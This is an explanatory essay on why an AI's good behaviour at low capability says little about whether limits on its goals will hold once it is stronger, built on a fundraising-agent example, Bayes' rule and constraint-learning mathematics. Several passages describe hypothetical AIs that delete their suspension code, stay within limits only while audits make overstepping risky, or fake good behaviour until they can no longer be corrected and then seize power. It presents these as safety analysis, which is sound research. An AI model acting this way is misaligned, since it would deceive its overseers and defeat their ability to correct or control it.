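# Untested restraint in AI systems: what training at low capability can and cannot show about limits on their goals

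## What does it mean for a limit on an AI's goals never to be tested?

An AI system can stay within a limit because it has no inclination to exceed it or because it lacks the means. The limit is untested while the system lacks the means, since its record of good behaviour will look the same whether or not it is inclined to go further. This matters for AI safety because developers train and check a system at one level of ability, and people may then use it, or its successor, at a higher one.

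### How training shapes behaviour

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the network to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. They then train it on its own behaviour. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring output more likely and low-scoring output less likely. Developers repeat this process many times. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, so that it can carry out a task over many steps.

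This kind of training scores what the model does. No step writes a goal directly into the weights, and an action the model never takes is never scored. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that no available method gives a system particular values with high reliability, so developers have to measure its tendencies afterwards. They also use a deliberately minimal definition of a goal, under which a system has a goal if attributing it helps predict how the system tends to behave. Words such as "wants" need mean no more than this, so a claim about an agent's goal is a claim about what the agent would do, including in situations it has not yet met.

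### An agent that raises money

Suppose a developer tells an agent to raise 100 units of money, but trains and tests it in a setting where at most 60 can be raised. The agent improves until it raises 60 every time. Training may have produced an agent that would stop at 100, or one that would keep going as long as there was money to raise, because the goal an agent learns need not match its instructions. Both agents would raise 60 on every run in this setting and earn the same score, so these runs cannot show whether the agent would stop at 100.

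The *feasible set* is everything the system can do with its skill, tools and access. For the fundraising agent, it contains every sum from 0 to 60. Economists call the edge of this set a constraint, a limit from outside that holds regardless of what the agent wants. A *goal bound* is a limit within the system's goals or dispositions, either a point past which it wants no more or a kind of action it will not take. An agent that would stop at 100 of its own accord has a goal bound at 100.

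A goal bound *binds* when the system could advance its other goals by exceeding it and would do so if the bound were absent. If the agent can raise at most 60, the bound at 100 does not bind, and removing it would change nothing observable. If the agent can raise up to 500, the bound binds, because the agent stops at 100 but would continue to 500 without it. Being able to exceed a bound is not enough to make it bind. An agent that could raise 500 but has no use for money beyond the first 50 would stop short of 100 anyway, so its stopping is no evidence that it has a bound there.

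A system is in the *weak regime* for a given bound until it has both the ability and the opportunity to exceed that bound, and in the *strong regime* after that. Both terms are relative to the bound, so the 60-unit setting is a weak regime for a bound at 100 and a strong one for a bound at 40. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article on how good behaviour in development can fail to carry over, describes the change as a move from a narrow space of options to a wider one, which happens when a system becomes smarter or gains more material options. Gaining material options requires no change to the weights. An agent with the skill to move money enters the strong regime when somebody gives it a password. The untested-regime argument is that good behaviour in the weak regime does not show that a goal bound will hold in the strong one.

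### Three kinds of bound

The simplest goal bound is a point of "enough". The fundraising agent values each unit up to 100 and is indifferent to any beyond that, so it values a sum *x* at min(*x*, 100). It has no reason to seek a surplus for its own sake, but because it is indifferent to a surplus rather than averse to it, it has no reason to avoid one either. If some donors might not pay, it will collect pledges for more than 100 to make sure that 100 arrives.

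A rule against certain means limits how an agent raises money, but not how much it raises. An agent that will never forge an invoice might still raise 500 honestly. This is a rule in the strict sense because it applies however much money is at stake.

A finite reluctance is easy to mistake for such a rule. Suppose the agent applies a penalty of 30 units to forgery. If forging invoices would add 20 units to what it gains from honest work, it refuses on every trial, though it would forge without the penalty. If forging would add 400 units, it forges. A bound can therefore constrain the agent in every test and hold each time, while the tests show only that the reluctance outweighs the largest gain on offer.

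### Capability and propensity

A moped with a top speed of 45 kilometres an hour cannot break a limit of 80. A year without a speeding fine on the open road therefore doesn't show whether its rider is careful or would ride at 120 given the chance. The rider lacks the *capability* to ride above 80 for now. The rider's habit of speeding, or of keeping to the limit, is a *propensity*, and it shows in how they ride once they buy a motorcycle.

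Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish capabilities from propensities in AI models in the same way. A model has a capability to do something if, barring unfavourable conditions, it would usually succeed if it tried. Its propensities are its behavioural tendencies, which here means what it tends to do when it is able to. Their example is a model that could teach someone to make a bioweapon but doesn't.

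Ability and propensity also affect test results differently. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard statistical model of test results, in which the chance of success on a task rises with ability and never falls. A propensity, however, can be too strong as well as too weak. If a test-taker is offered 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars or a 1% chance of 500, the middle option is best because it is worth 15 dollars on average, compared with 10 and 5 for the others. Overcautious and reckless test-takers both miss it. The researchers therefore multiply two S-shaped curves, one for each edge of an ideal band, so that the chance of success rises as the propensity enters the band and falls as it leaves.

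The test questions were deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer would reflect a model's tendencies rather than a lack of ability. In effect, this put every model in the strong regime before measurement. The method works for risk aversion or a preference for red over blue, but there is no equally direct way to measure a model's tendencies toward an act it cannot yet perform.

Inferring a lack of capability from a failed test is no safer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but allocates them poorly because of a gender or age bias. Someone who measured only its output would attribute the poor allocations to a lack of skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes more generally between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully showing it. A failed test establishes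 a lack of performance, but it doesn't establish that the act lies outside the feasible set.

### Five explanations for one record

A system that has never exceeded a limit may really be bounded. Four other explanations fit the same record.

An AI may stay within a limit only because it is unable to cross it. *Context disaster* describes a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, its best method is to make people happy, and it passes many tests. Its aim never changes, but once it develops molecular nanotechnology, it can serve that aim far better by producing vast numbers of tiny molecular smiley faces.

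An AI may be unaware that it could remove a limit. In another of the article's cases, programmers install code that suspends the AI whenever it detects a certain class of bad thought, so that they can edit the AI's goals. The code works as intended until a more advanced version of the AI considers what the code is for, concludes that it can only hinder the AI's current goals, and deletes it. The AI may have been able to delete the code for some time before it saw a reason to.

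An AI may keep to a limit only because it might be caught exceeding it. Suppose a fundraising agent wants as much money as possible and can raise at most 500, but loses everything if auditors catch it going past 100. If the chance of being caught is *p*, continuing to 500 yields 500 × (1 − *p*) on average, while stopping at 100 yields a certain 100. The agent therefore stops if *p* is above 0.8. If it could raise 2,000, it would stop only if *p* were above 0.95. An audit that catches nine offenders in ten would therefore deter the weaker agent but not the stronger one.

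An AI may also behave well now so that it can act differently once it is safe to do so. *Context disaster* describes an AI that realizes its preferences differ from what its programmers intended, and that they will edit it if they notice. It therefore behaves as they hope until they can no longer correct it. In a reply reproduced in the article, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this with a con man. In his example, someone is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a thief steal ten billion. Asking that person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't show whether they are honest, since an altruist and a con man would both hand them over.

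Unlike a deterred agent, a waiting agent will pass up a small opportunity that is safe and rewarding if taking it might prevent the agent from taking a larger one later. A deterred agent judges each opportunity by its own risk and reward, so it takes one when nobody is watching.

The explanations predict different behavior when the system gains power, though some do so only after a further change. The table shows how the fundraising agent behaves under each explanation as its ceiling rises from 60 to 500. The bounded agent's goal is fully met at 100, while the other agents' goals always favor more money.

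| Explanation | When the ceiling rises to 500 | What would take the agent past 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Really bounded | Raises 100 and stops | Nothing, apart from a margin for safety |
| Unable | Raises 500 | The higher ceiling itself |
| Unaware | Stays at 60 | Finding the new source of money |
| Deterred | Raises 100 and stops | A lapse in the audit, or a larger prize |
| Waiting | Raises 100 and stops | A point at which nobody can retrain it or take the money back |

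Greater power therefore reveals whether only the ceiling held an agent back. The bounded, deterred and waiting agents all still stop at 100, so a developer who sees an agent stop there has ruled out only the explanation that the ceiling alone held it back. More than one explanation can also be true of the same agent. While the ceiling is at 60, inability is enough to explain the whole record, so the record can't show whether another explanation is also true.

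These explanations do not always deserve equal weight. Inability and unawareness require only weakness or ignorance, so they apply to even the simplest program. Deterrence requires the system to anticipate what its overseers will notice and do. Waiting also requires a goal that extends beyond the present task and, as *Context disaster* observes, enough skill at modelling people and hiding intentions to keep up the pretence. A developer can set aside both deterrence and waiting for a system without those abilities, but they become harder to dismiss as the system grows capable enough to reach the limit.

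### Why growing ability raises the stakes

The distinction matters in practice because AI systems' abilities are growing. If a system could never exceed a limit, it would be safe in that respect whatever its goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the figure rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own estimates, and they vary widely by type of work. For example, the figure is 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

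People disagree about how much such numbers mean. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in practice. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, agents at OpenAI manage tasks of about 16 minutes and agents at Google manage tasks of about nine. He agrees that the tasks are getting longer, but much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

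Each such gain in capability widens the range of things a system can do, and may move some bound on its goals from the weak regime into the strong one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect propensities to matter more as capability grows, because inability will prevent fewer dangerous acts. Developers cannot count on seeing this shift in advance. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, states that current tests are generally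 not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

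## Why might good behaviour from a weak system say little about a strong one?

The untested-regime argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train and test a system while it is in the weak regime for some goal bound.
2. In that regime, a system without the bound can behave exactly as a system with the bound would.
3. When two hypotheses predict the same observations equally well, those observations give no reason to prefer either one.
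4. The system, or a successor built in the same way, later enters the strong regime, where its behaviour depends on whether it has the bound.
5. Therefore, good behaviour in the weak regime does not show that the bound will hold in the strong one.

The third premise follows from Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An agent that can raise at most 60 units of money will raise 60 whether or not it would stop at 100, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A developer who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a bound should have the same odds after ten thousand such runs.

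This lack of evidence does not imply that the bound is absent, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a pessimist's odds unchanged too. The developer may have other grounds for confidence, such as experience of what a training method usually produces. Anyone who predicts that the agent will go past 100 needs a further argument.

Plato gives an older form of the argument in the *Republic*, where Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon goes further than the argument above by claiming that anyone with such a ring would do the same.

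### Testing in confinement

An obvious response is to test the system thoroughly before releasing it. The legal scholar John Danaher raised this as the "safety test objection" to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Developers could test an AI in a constrained environment, and rigorous enough tests should ensure that it posed no threat to humanity's survival. *Context disaster* quotes the objection and adds a version in which a careful engineer watches each AI while it is weak and discards any that misbehave, so that only benevolent ones ever become strong.

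The article's reply compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. If someone draws 300 balls at random, putting each one back, and all are white, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the balls are black. The calculation works only because every draw comes from the same barrel, so it gives no guarantee about a second barrel, however many balls they draw from the first.

A critic could use this reply to doubt almost anything. We could treat the electron's mass before 1 January 2017 and its mass afterwards as two separate barrels, yet nobody doubts that the earlier measurements still apply. *Context disaster* accepts this point. Draws from one barrel can tell us something about a similar one, so the reply works only if there are particular reasons to think that a weak AI and a strong AI differ in a way that matters. Without such reasons, the lack of a statistical guarantee is not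 a reason for alarm.

The article also lists ways a plan to test first could fail before this question arises. The fastest-moving project might have careless leaders. Every AI that developers know how to build might fail the tests, until somebody lowers the standard. The confinement might leak, because the people observing the AI connect it to the outside world. The AI might also gain ability faster than anyone expects, or modify itself before it is sophisticated enough to foresee the results. Better management or engineering could address each of these problems. The untested-regime argument applies even if the confinement holds and the AI passes every honest test.

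Passing tests in confinement is still some evidence that an AI has the bound. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI has the bound, a 20% chance that it lacks the bound and will show this in confinement, and a 20% chance that it lacks the bound but will behave there like a bounded AI. If the AI passes every test, the developer can rule out the second possibility, and the chance of a bound rises to 60 in 80, or 75%. Further tests of the same kind leave it at 75%. Danaher is therefore right that testing removes some dangerous systems, but testing would ensure safety only if no AI that lacked the bound could pass as bounded in confinement.

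### The same goal with more options

*Context disaster* gives two main reasons to expect an AI to behave differently once it becomes more capable, and sets both out in a semi-formal model. Let *V* measure how good an outcome is by people's true values, with 0 for the outcome in which nobody runs the AI. Let *U* be the AI's utility function, which scores each outcome by how strongly the AI prefers it. A policy is a plan of action. The AI can devise only the policies in a narrow set, Π₁, while it is weak, and those in a wider set, Π₂, later on.

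In each period the AI follows the policy with the highest expected *U* that it has worked out how to achieve. Call its choice from the narrow set π₁ and its choice from the wider set π₂. Writing E(*V* | π) for the average value of *V* if the AI follows policy π, weighted by probability, the problem arises when

E(*V* | π₁) > 0 but E(*V* | π₂) < 0.

*U* is the same function in both periods. Only the set of options has changed.

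Suppose the fundraising agent values every unit of money equally, so that *U* = *x* when it raises *x*. The value to people, *V*, rises by 1 for each unit up to 100 but falls by 2 for each unit beyond that, because the extra money comes from donors who cannot spare it. While the agent can raise at most 60, its best policy yields a *V* of 60. Once it can raise 500, its best policy yields a *V* of 100 − (2 × 400), or −700. An agent with a goal bounded at 100 would also yield 60 under the first limit, but would yield 100 under the second.

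The model makes the simplifying assumptions that an AI has one consistent utility function and that human values are coherent. But it is enough to show that an AI can pass every early test and later do great harm without ever having hidden anything. The agent in this example doesn't need to know that it is being tested, or even that people have preferences about what it does.

*Context disaster* shows the same mechanism at an earlier stage in a fable about the smile-producing AI. The AI gains control of some simple robots and discovers that tickling people also makes them smile. It is pursuing the same goal in a new way and has not deceived anyone. The programmers respond by changing its goal to exclude tickling.

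Human evolution is a real example. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are especially interested in how new technology can expose a mismatch of this kind. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but the availability of condoms showed that people's desires were not aimed at having descendants as such. Early humans' behaviour could not have revealed a willingness to use contraception, because the option did not exist, not because they were concealing it.

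An AI of this sort hides nothing, so a developer who offered it the new option under supervision would see the problem. But it is hard to think of the option beforehand and to offer it safely, and fixing problems one at a time does not remove this difficulty. According to *Context disaster*, a patch may block one expression of a tendency but leave the tendency in place, so that it reappears when the AI has more policies to choose from.

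The article also describes how an AI could fail once it has more computation, even if it gains no new material options and was never deceitful. It might behave sensibly while it considers ordinary explanations of the world, then start to consider stranger ones in which its choices have a tiny probability of affecting an immense number of lives. If its goal gives such effects unlimited weight, these remote possibilities could dominate its decisions.

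### Waiting for a better moment

The second kind of failure in the fable begins when the AI becomes better at understanding people and learns from Wikipedia that heroin would make them extremely "happy" as its goal defines the word. It also remembers that the programmers altered its goal after the tickling. If it gave anyone heroin now, the programmers would alter the goal again, and the AI expects to produce far more "happiness" if its goal stays the same. It therefore refrains, and behaves in whatever way it thinks will reassure the programmers until they can no longer interfere.

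Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term *treacherous turn* for the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to succeed against people and turns on them without warning. Until then, its behaviour may even improve as it becomes more intelligent, because it better understands what its overseers hope to see. Better training and better concealment would therefore each be expected to produce a steady fall in bad behaviour from one model to the next.

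In the formal model, the two mechanisms differ in the outcome the AI expects from its early policy. The table gives the expected value of *V* in each case.

| Policy and whose estimate | New options, no deceit | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| π₁, by the programmers while the AI is weak | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| π₁, by the AI at the same time | Above 0 | Below 0 |
| π₂, by the AI once it is strong | Below 0 | Below 0 |

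The programmers' estimate is above 0 in both columns. In a treacherous turn, the AI already knows that its current policy will end badly for people, although it may expect the results to look good until it acts. A more detailed version of the model therefore has separate totals of *V* for the period before the AI acts and for the whole future. Unlike the programmers, the AI foresees both that the first total is positive and that the second is negative.

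In a reply to Danaher, Yudkowsky applies Bayes' rule to this case by comparing it with a con man who hands over five-dollar bills. An altruist would hand them over too, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1. Yudkowsky concludes that the short-term results of a strategic agent's actions cannot provide strong evidence about its long-term conduct.

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, argues that this line of reasoning has a serious drawback, because it seems to imply that no amount of empirical evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn. The paper compares people who fear such a turn with religious thinkers who hold that apparent evils may serve a good purpose beyond human understanding. If an AI that seems good may secretly be bad, then a God who seems to permit evil may secretly be good, and observation appears to provide no evidence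 in either case.

The comparison overlooks that one hidden motive is easier to explain than the other. As *Context disaster* points out, a con man has an obvious reason to cultivate a warm handshake, whereas it takes a strained story to explain why a benevolent being would create malaria. Yudkowsky also doesn't rule out all evidence. An investor who gives no weight to handshakes could still trust an entrepreneur who had worn a thought recorder since birth, because the recorder would have captured the entrepreneur's first thought about how to fool it. Developers might similarly keep a permanent log of an AI's reasoning, in the hope of catching its first intention to hide something. Danaher's worry therefore applies only to people who accept nothing but outward behaviour as evidence.

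### Designing for unlimited power

If tests of a weak system cannot show how a strong one would behave, designers can ask a hypothetical question instead. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks what would happen if an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If it would do harm, the designers should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such power, because only ignorance or weakness is holding it back.

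The article compares this with a flaw in rocket software. If NASA found that a certain alignment of four planets would make an engine explode, its engineers would conclude that the software handled some general case wrongly and would fix it, even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years.

An AI can pass the test by stopping when it gains unlimited power; it doesn't have to use that power well. A design that relies on programmers to notice a sudden gain in ability and press a pause button fails, because the gain might come faster than they can react. A design could pass if the AI detects the gain itself and suspends its operation until the programmers approve. Arbital also favours listing the plans an AI may use rather than those it may not, so that new options stay forbidden until somebody permits them. Physical barriers, such as a cage that blocks radio signals, are still useful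 as a backup.

One commenter on the article objects that this asks too much of a system made of many parts, because it would have to stay safe even if only one part became all-knowing. The commenter adds that designers may be able to say fairly precisely how large a gap between the parts is tolerable. The reply is that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead and limit it or shut down. This answers the objection only if detection works at gaps larger than any the designers have seen, where it would be untested.

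The omnipotence test gives developers a standard to aim for but no way to check whether a trained model, whose goals nobody wrote as code, would meet it.

### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, develops it further. "Before" is the period when an AI does not see itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone, and "After" is the period when it does. Researchers have to make the AI safe during the first period in a way that keeps it safe in the second.

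They illustrate the gap with someone who is thinking of making a co-worker dictator of the country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. He may behave perfectly, but the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up or refuse him the real job. The trial gives him no opportunity comparable to having the army intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election. One would expect him to behave well in the trial whether he was decent, afraid or biding his time.

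Researchers might also try to read an AI's internal states or stage fake opportunities to misbehave, but If Anyone Builds It argues that applying the results to a real opportunity depends on an untested theory of how minds work and how they change as they become more capable. Similarly, Newton's mechanics predicted a vast range of ordinary events very well, but it would fail for a delivery sent between stars at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

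Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes, but they think this takes a strong predictive theory and that the field of AI lacks one. They also hold that the first failure could kill everyone, and conclude that researchers should not rush to make AI as capable as possible. The untested-regime argument shows only that a good record is not enough. Their conclusion also depends on how bad a failure would be and how little researchers understand.

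Carlsmith starts from a similar point in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), where he calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Generalization means carrying learned behaviour over to new cases. He explained in a talk that September that an "input" is the whole situation in which an AI acts. An input is *dangerous* if it gives the AI an option with a non-trivial chance of disempowering humanity, and *safe* otherwise. Developers can train and test on safe inputs, but the AI must then reject the dangerous options the first time it meets them and every time after.

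A safe input may involve either a weaker AI or an equally capable one in confinement, and Carlsmith considers the difference important. He would prefer that developers increase an AI's ability while it is still confined, study the finished system there, and only then give it more freedom. Otherwise they would be dealing with an unfamiliar system when it first had the chance to seize power.

He does not think a first attempt is necessarily hopeless. He is confident that a friend who has never had a gun would not shoot him if handed one, and people landed on the Moon at the first try. But, as he acknowledges, his friend also doesn't want to go to prison, so the gun example shows that people can predict behaviour in a new situation, not that they can tell good character from fear of punishment.

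Carlsmith lists five things that make the task harder with AI. Developers may be unable to judge whether an AI is behaving well, or to make it behave well even when they can judge. They cannot create every situation they would like to test. The AI may be working against them, and its reasoning is hard to understand. As an AI becomes more capable, fewer inputs are safe to give it. For example, talking to a sufficiently manipulative AI might be dangerous even in a laboratory.

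His proposal, which Carlsmith restates in the essay on human-like motivations, has four steps:

1. Ensure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and that the methods for checking this are accurate.
2. Ensure that it is not faking good behaviour there in order to mislead its developers.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over between safe inputs, until there is good reason for confidence that it will also follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.
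4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power and similar acts.

Steps 2 and 3 correspond to the two mechanisms in *Context disaster*. Step 2 deals with the treacherous turn, and step 3 deals with everything that could go wrong in an AI that is hiding nothing. Carlsmith describes the plan mainly as a way to divide up the problem, and says that the first three steps will require significant scientific progress.

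Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, that nobody can safely run the decisive test, that success on safe inputs is no guarantee, and that a scheming AI would undermine the evidence. They disagree about how much an AI's situation has to change between the safe inputs and the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. For instance, developers might keep training an AI on a random sample of its real work, so that checked and unchecked tasks looked the same to it.

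They also disagree about how closely an AI's motives must match what its developers intended. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI might still refuse to lie when a lie would win it power. For safety, the two concepts need to agree only in the dangerous situations that actually arise, and where they differ, the result may be odd behaviour rather than a bid for power. He finds it somewhat reassuring that image classifiers often work well on unfamiliar pictures.

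Carlsmith accepts that two different motives can produce the same record of behaviour, but denies that the difference between them must be catastrophic. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats missing evidence as proof of danger. But it gives no assurance about a particular AI, and he recognises that unfamiliar motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict. He also doubts that developers should give AIs absolute prohibitions, because an AI might become obsessed with avoiding the slightest risk of breaking one. Without absolute prohibitions, a rule against seizing power would have finite weight, and developers would need to know whether it outweighed the appeal of a real chance to seize power, which they had never been able to offer the AI.

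## What can training data reveal about a limit that is never reached?

An agent's record of good behaviour while it is weak rules out some of the goals it might have, but not others. The fundraising agent is simple enough that we can work out which goals remain possible.

Let goal A be to raise as much money as possible, so that a sum *x* is worth *x* to the agent. Let goal B be best satisfied at some sum *b*, with every unit beyond it making things worse. One formula for goal B is

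*U*(*x*) = *b* − |*x* − *b*|,

which equals *x* up to *b* and then falls by 1 for each further unit. An agent with this goal avoids a surplus, whereas an agent that merely has "enough" at *b* is indifferent to one.

Suppose the agent can raise any sum up to a ceiling *c*. With goal A it raises *c*. With goal B it gets as close to *b* as it can, so it raises the smaller of *b* and *c*. The developer wants 100 units, so each run earns one point per unit up to 100 and loses one point for each unit beyond that.

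| Agent's goal | Sum raised, ceiling 60 | Score | Sum raised, ceiling 120 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always more) | 60 | 60 | 120 | 80 |
| B with *b* = 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B with *b* = 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| B with *b* = 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| B with *b* = 150 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 80 |

While the ceiling is at 60, training can eliminate the goal with *b* at 40, because an agent with that goal stops early and scores less. Goal A and every goal B with *b* at 60 or more lead to the same sum and the same score, so the scores give no basis for selecting one over another, however long training lasts. The developer's scoring rule penalises going past 100, but no run gets that far, so training would have gone the same way without the penalty.

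Once the ceiling rises to 120, only the agent with *b* at 100 earns full marks, so training can favour its goal over the others. However, this agent gives up only 20 units by stopping, and the ceiling is still too low for training to distinguish goal A from a goal B with *b* at 150.

The tie at 60 is exact because every attainable sum has the same value under goal A as under the surviving versions of goal B. Other bounded goals might value these sums differently. Suppose an agent's satisfaction falls with the square of its distance from 100, so that each extra unit matters less as it gets closer. Given a choice between 40 units for certain and a coin flip between 60 and 22, this agent would take the certain 40, while an agent with goal A would take the flip because it averages 41. A developer could observe this difference without raising the ceiling.

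Choosing the certain 40 still wouldn't establish a bound. An agent that values each sum at its square root would make the same choice, yet it always wants more money. The choice shows that extra units are worth less to the agent as the sum grows. The developer has to assume a particular curve and extend it beyond the observed range to say where their value reaches zero, if it ever does.

### Reluctance of finite strength

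An agent that stops at 100 when it could have raised 120 may have goal B with *b* at 100. Or it may want to raise as much as possible but have a finite reluctance to go past 100, as it might to forge invoices. If that reluctance acts as a fixed penalty *w*, the agent stops at 100 only while *w* is larger than *c* − 100, the gain from continuing to the ceiling.

For any act, if the agent refuses every gain on offer and the largest was *g*, the developer learns only that *w* exceeds *g*. A strict rule corresponds to an infinite *w*, which the developer cannot confirm with finite offers.

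Statisticians call data of this kind *censored*. A manufacturer who tests light bulbs for 1,000 hours learns the exact lifetime of a bulb that fails after 700 hours, but learns only that a bulb still burning at the end lasts more than 1,000 hours. Similarly, in the fundraising record, a sum below the ceiling reveals *b* exactly, provided that nothing else made the agent stop, while a sum at the ceiling shows only that *b* is at least that high.

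Testing more bulbs for 1,000 hours gives a better estimate of how many last that long, but it doesn't show how much longer the survivors will last. Similarly, ten thousand refusals at a stake of 20 units help rule out an agent that refuses only some of the time, but they narrow the possible values of a fixed *w* no further than a single refusal does. To learn more about *w*, the developer has to raise the stake.

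An acceptance puts an upper bound on *w*. If the agent refuses 20 units and accepts 400, *w* lies between the two, and the developer can narrow the range by testing intermediate stakes. This works for small frauds in a test account. A developer cannot find an upper bound this way for an act such as seizing power, because that would mean letting the agent succeed.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same ambiguity in route planning. The shortest route to a destination earns 10 points and passes through a certain place. A detour around that place earns 9, and an expert always takes it. An observer could conclude that the place is off limits, or that the expert loses more than 1 point by passing through it.

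If the penalty is 2 points, the short route is worth only 8, so both explanations predict the detour. In a setting where the detour earns 7, an agent that treats the place as off limits still takes the detour, while an agent that applies the penalty takes the short route.

### Why an unreached limit drops out of the mathematics

The fundraising example has one quantity and one bound, but the result is more general. It follows from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution to a smooth optimisation problem with limits, under mild technical assumptions. In optimisation, "constraint" means any limit on the solution, including one from the agent's own goals.

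Suppose an agent maximises *f*(*x*) subject to several constraints, each written in the form *gᵢ*(*x*) ≤ 0. The conditions give each constraint a number λᵢ, called its multiplier. At the best solution *x*\*, they require that:

- ∇*f*(*x*\*) = Σ λᵢ ∇*gᵢ*(*x*\*), where ∇ is the gradient, or direction and rate of steepest increase
- *gᵢ*(*x*\*) ≤ 0, so the solution respects every constraint
- λᵢ ≥ 0, so no multiplier is negative
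- λᵢ *gᵢ*(*x*\*) = 0, a requirement known as complementary slackness

A constraint is *slack* if the solution lies strictly inside it, so that *gᵢ*(*x*\*) < 0. By the last condition, its multiplier must then be 0, so its term disappears from the first equation. This fits the usual interpretation of a multiplier as the rate at which the agent would gain from loosening the constraint slightly, because the agent gains nothing from loosening a limit it has not reached.

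For the fundraising agent, let *f*(*x*) = *x*, with the constraints *x* ≤ 60 for the ceiling and *x* ≤ 100 for the bound. The first equation becomes 1 = λ₁ + λ₂. The solution, *x* = 60, is 40 below the bound, so λ₂ is 0 and λ₁ is 1. We could change the bound to 80 or a million, or delete it, and 60 would still satisfy every condition. If the ceiling rises to 120, the solution moves to 100, where λ₁ is 0 and λ₂ is 1.

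The conditions compare a solution only with its close neighbours, so they can miss a better one further away. Suppose the best campaign of any size up to 100 has size 60, because slightly larger ones need an expensive office, but a campaign of size 150 would be better still. An agent with a bound at 100 chooses 60. The bound is slack and has a multiplier of 0, yet without it the agent would choose 150. An observer who knew the agent's goal and all its options could therefore infer from the choice of 60 that some limit ruled out 150, even though the agent never reached that limit.

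Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, prove a related result for robots. An observer who assumes that an expert's route is the best possible can learn at least as much about forbidden areas as one who assumes only that no small change would improve it. In one example, an infinitely thin barrier is enough to explain why no small change would improve the route, so the second observer cannot establish that any area is forbidden.

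An agent that passes up a distant opportunity gives us evidence about its bound only if it could have taken that opportunity. In the original example, the agent could not raise more than 60 by any method, so neither kind of comparison reveals its bound.

### Working back from routes to forbidden areas

Roboticists often want a robot to learn where not to go by watching an expert. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the observer knows the expert's goal, such as taking the shortest path, and knows which movements are physically possible. If a shorter path was possible and the expert did not take it, that path must break some unknown rule. Their method generates many such paths, then searches for a forbidden region that would explain why the expert avoided them all.

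They illustrate this with a five-by-five grid in which the forbidden cells form a U. Each of the 25 cells could be allowed or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps. Four demonstrated paths show that the cells they cross are allowed, which leaves 256 maps. The shorter paths that the expert avoided rule out all but three of these. Watching the expert on more tasks cannot reduce the number further, because two cells remain in doubt and no task offers a shorter path that would test one of them without the other.

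The paper also proves that if a robot moves at most Δ*x* in one step, an observer can be sure that a point is forbidden only if it lies within Δ*x* of the forbidden region's edge. To be sure, the observer needs a path that the expert avoided and on which no other point could be the reason. A path that reaches deeper than Δ*x* must already have been inside the region one step earlier, so the expert might have avoided the path because of that earlier point alone. If the motion is continuous, the observer can be sure only about points on the boundary.

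If a hiker always walks around a lake, that is evidence that she won't cross the shoreline, but it doesn't show whether she would object to standing on an island in the middle.

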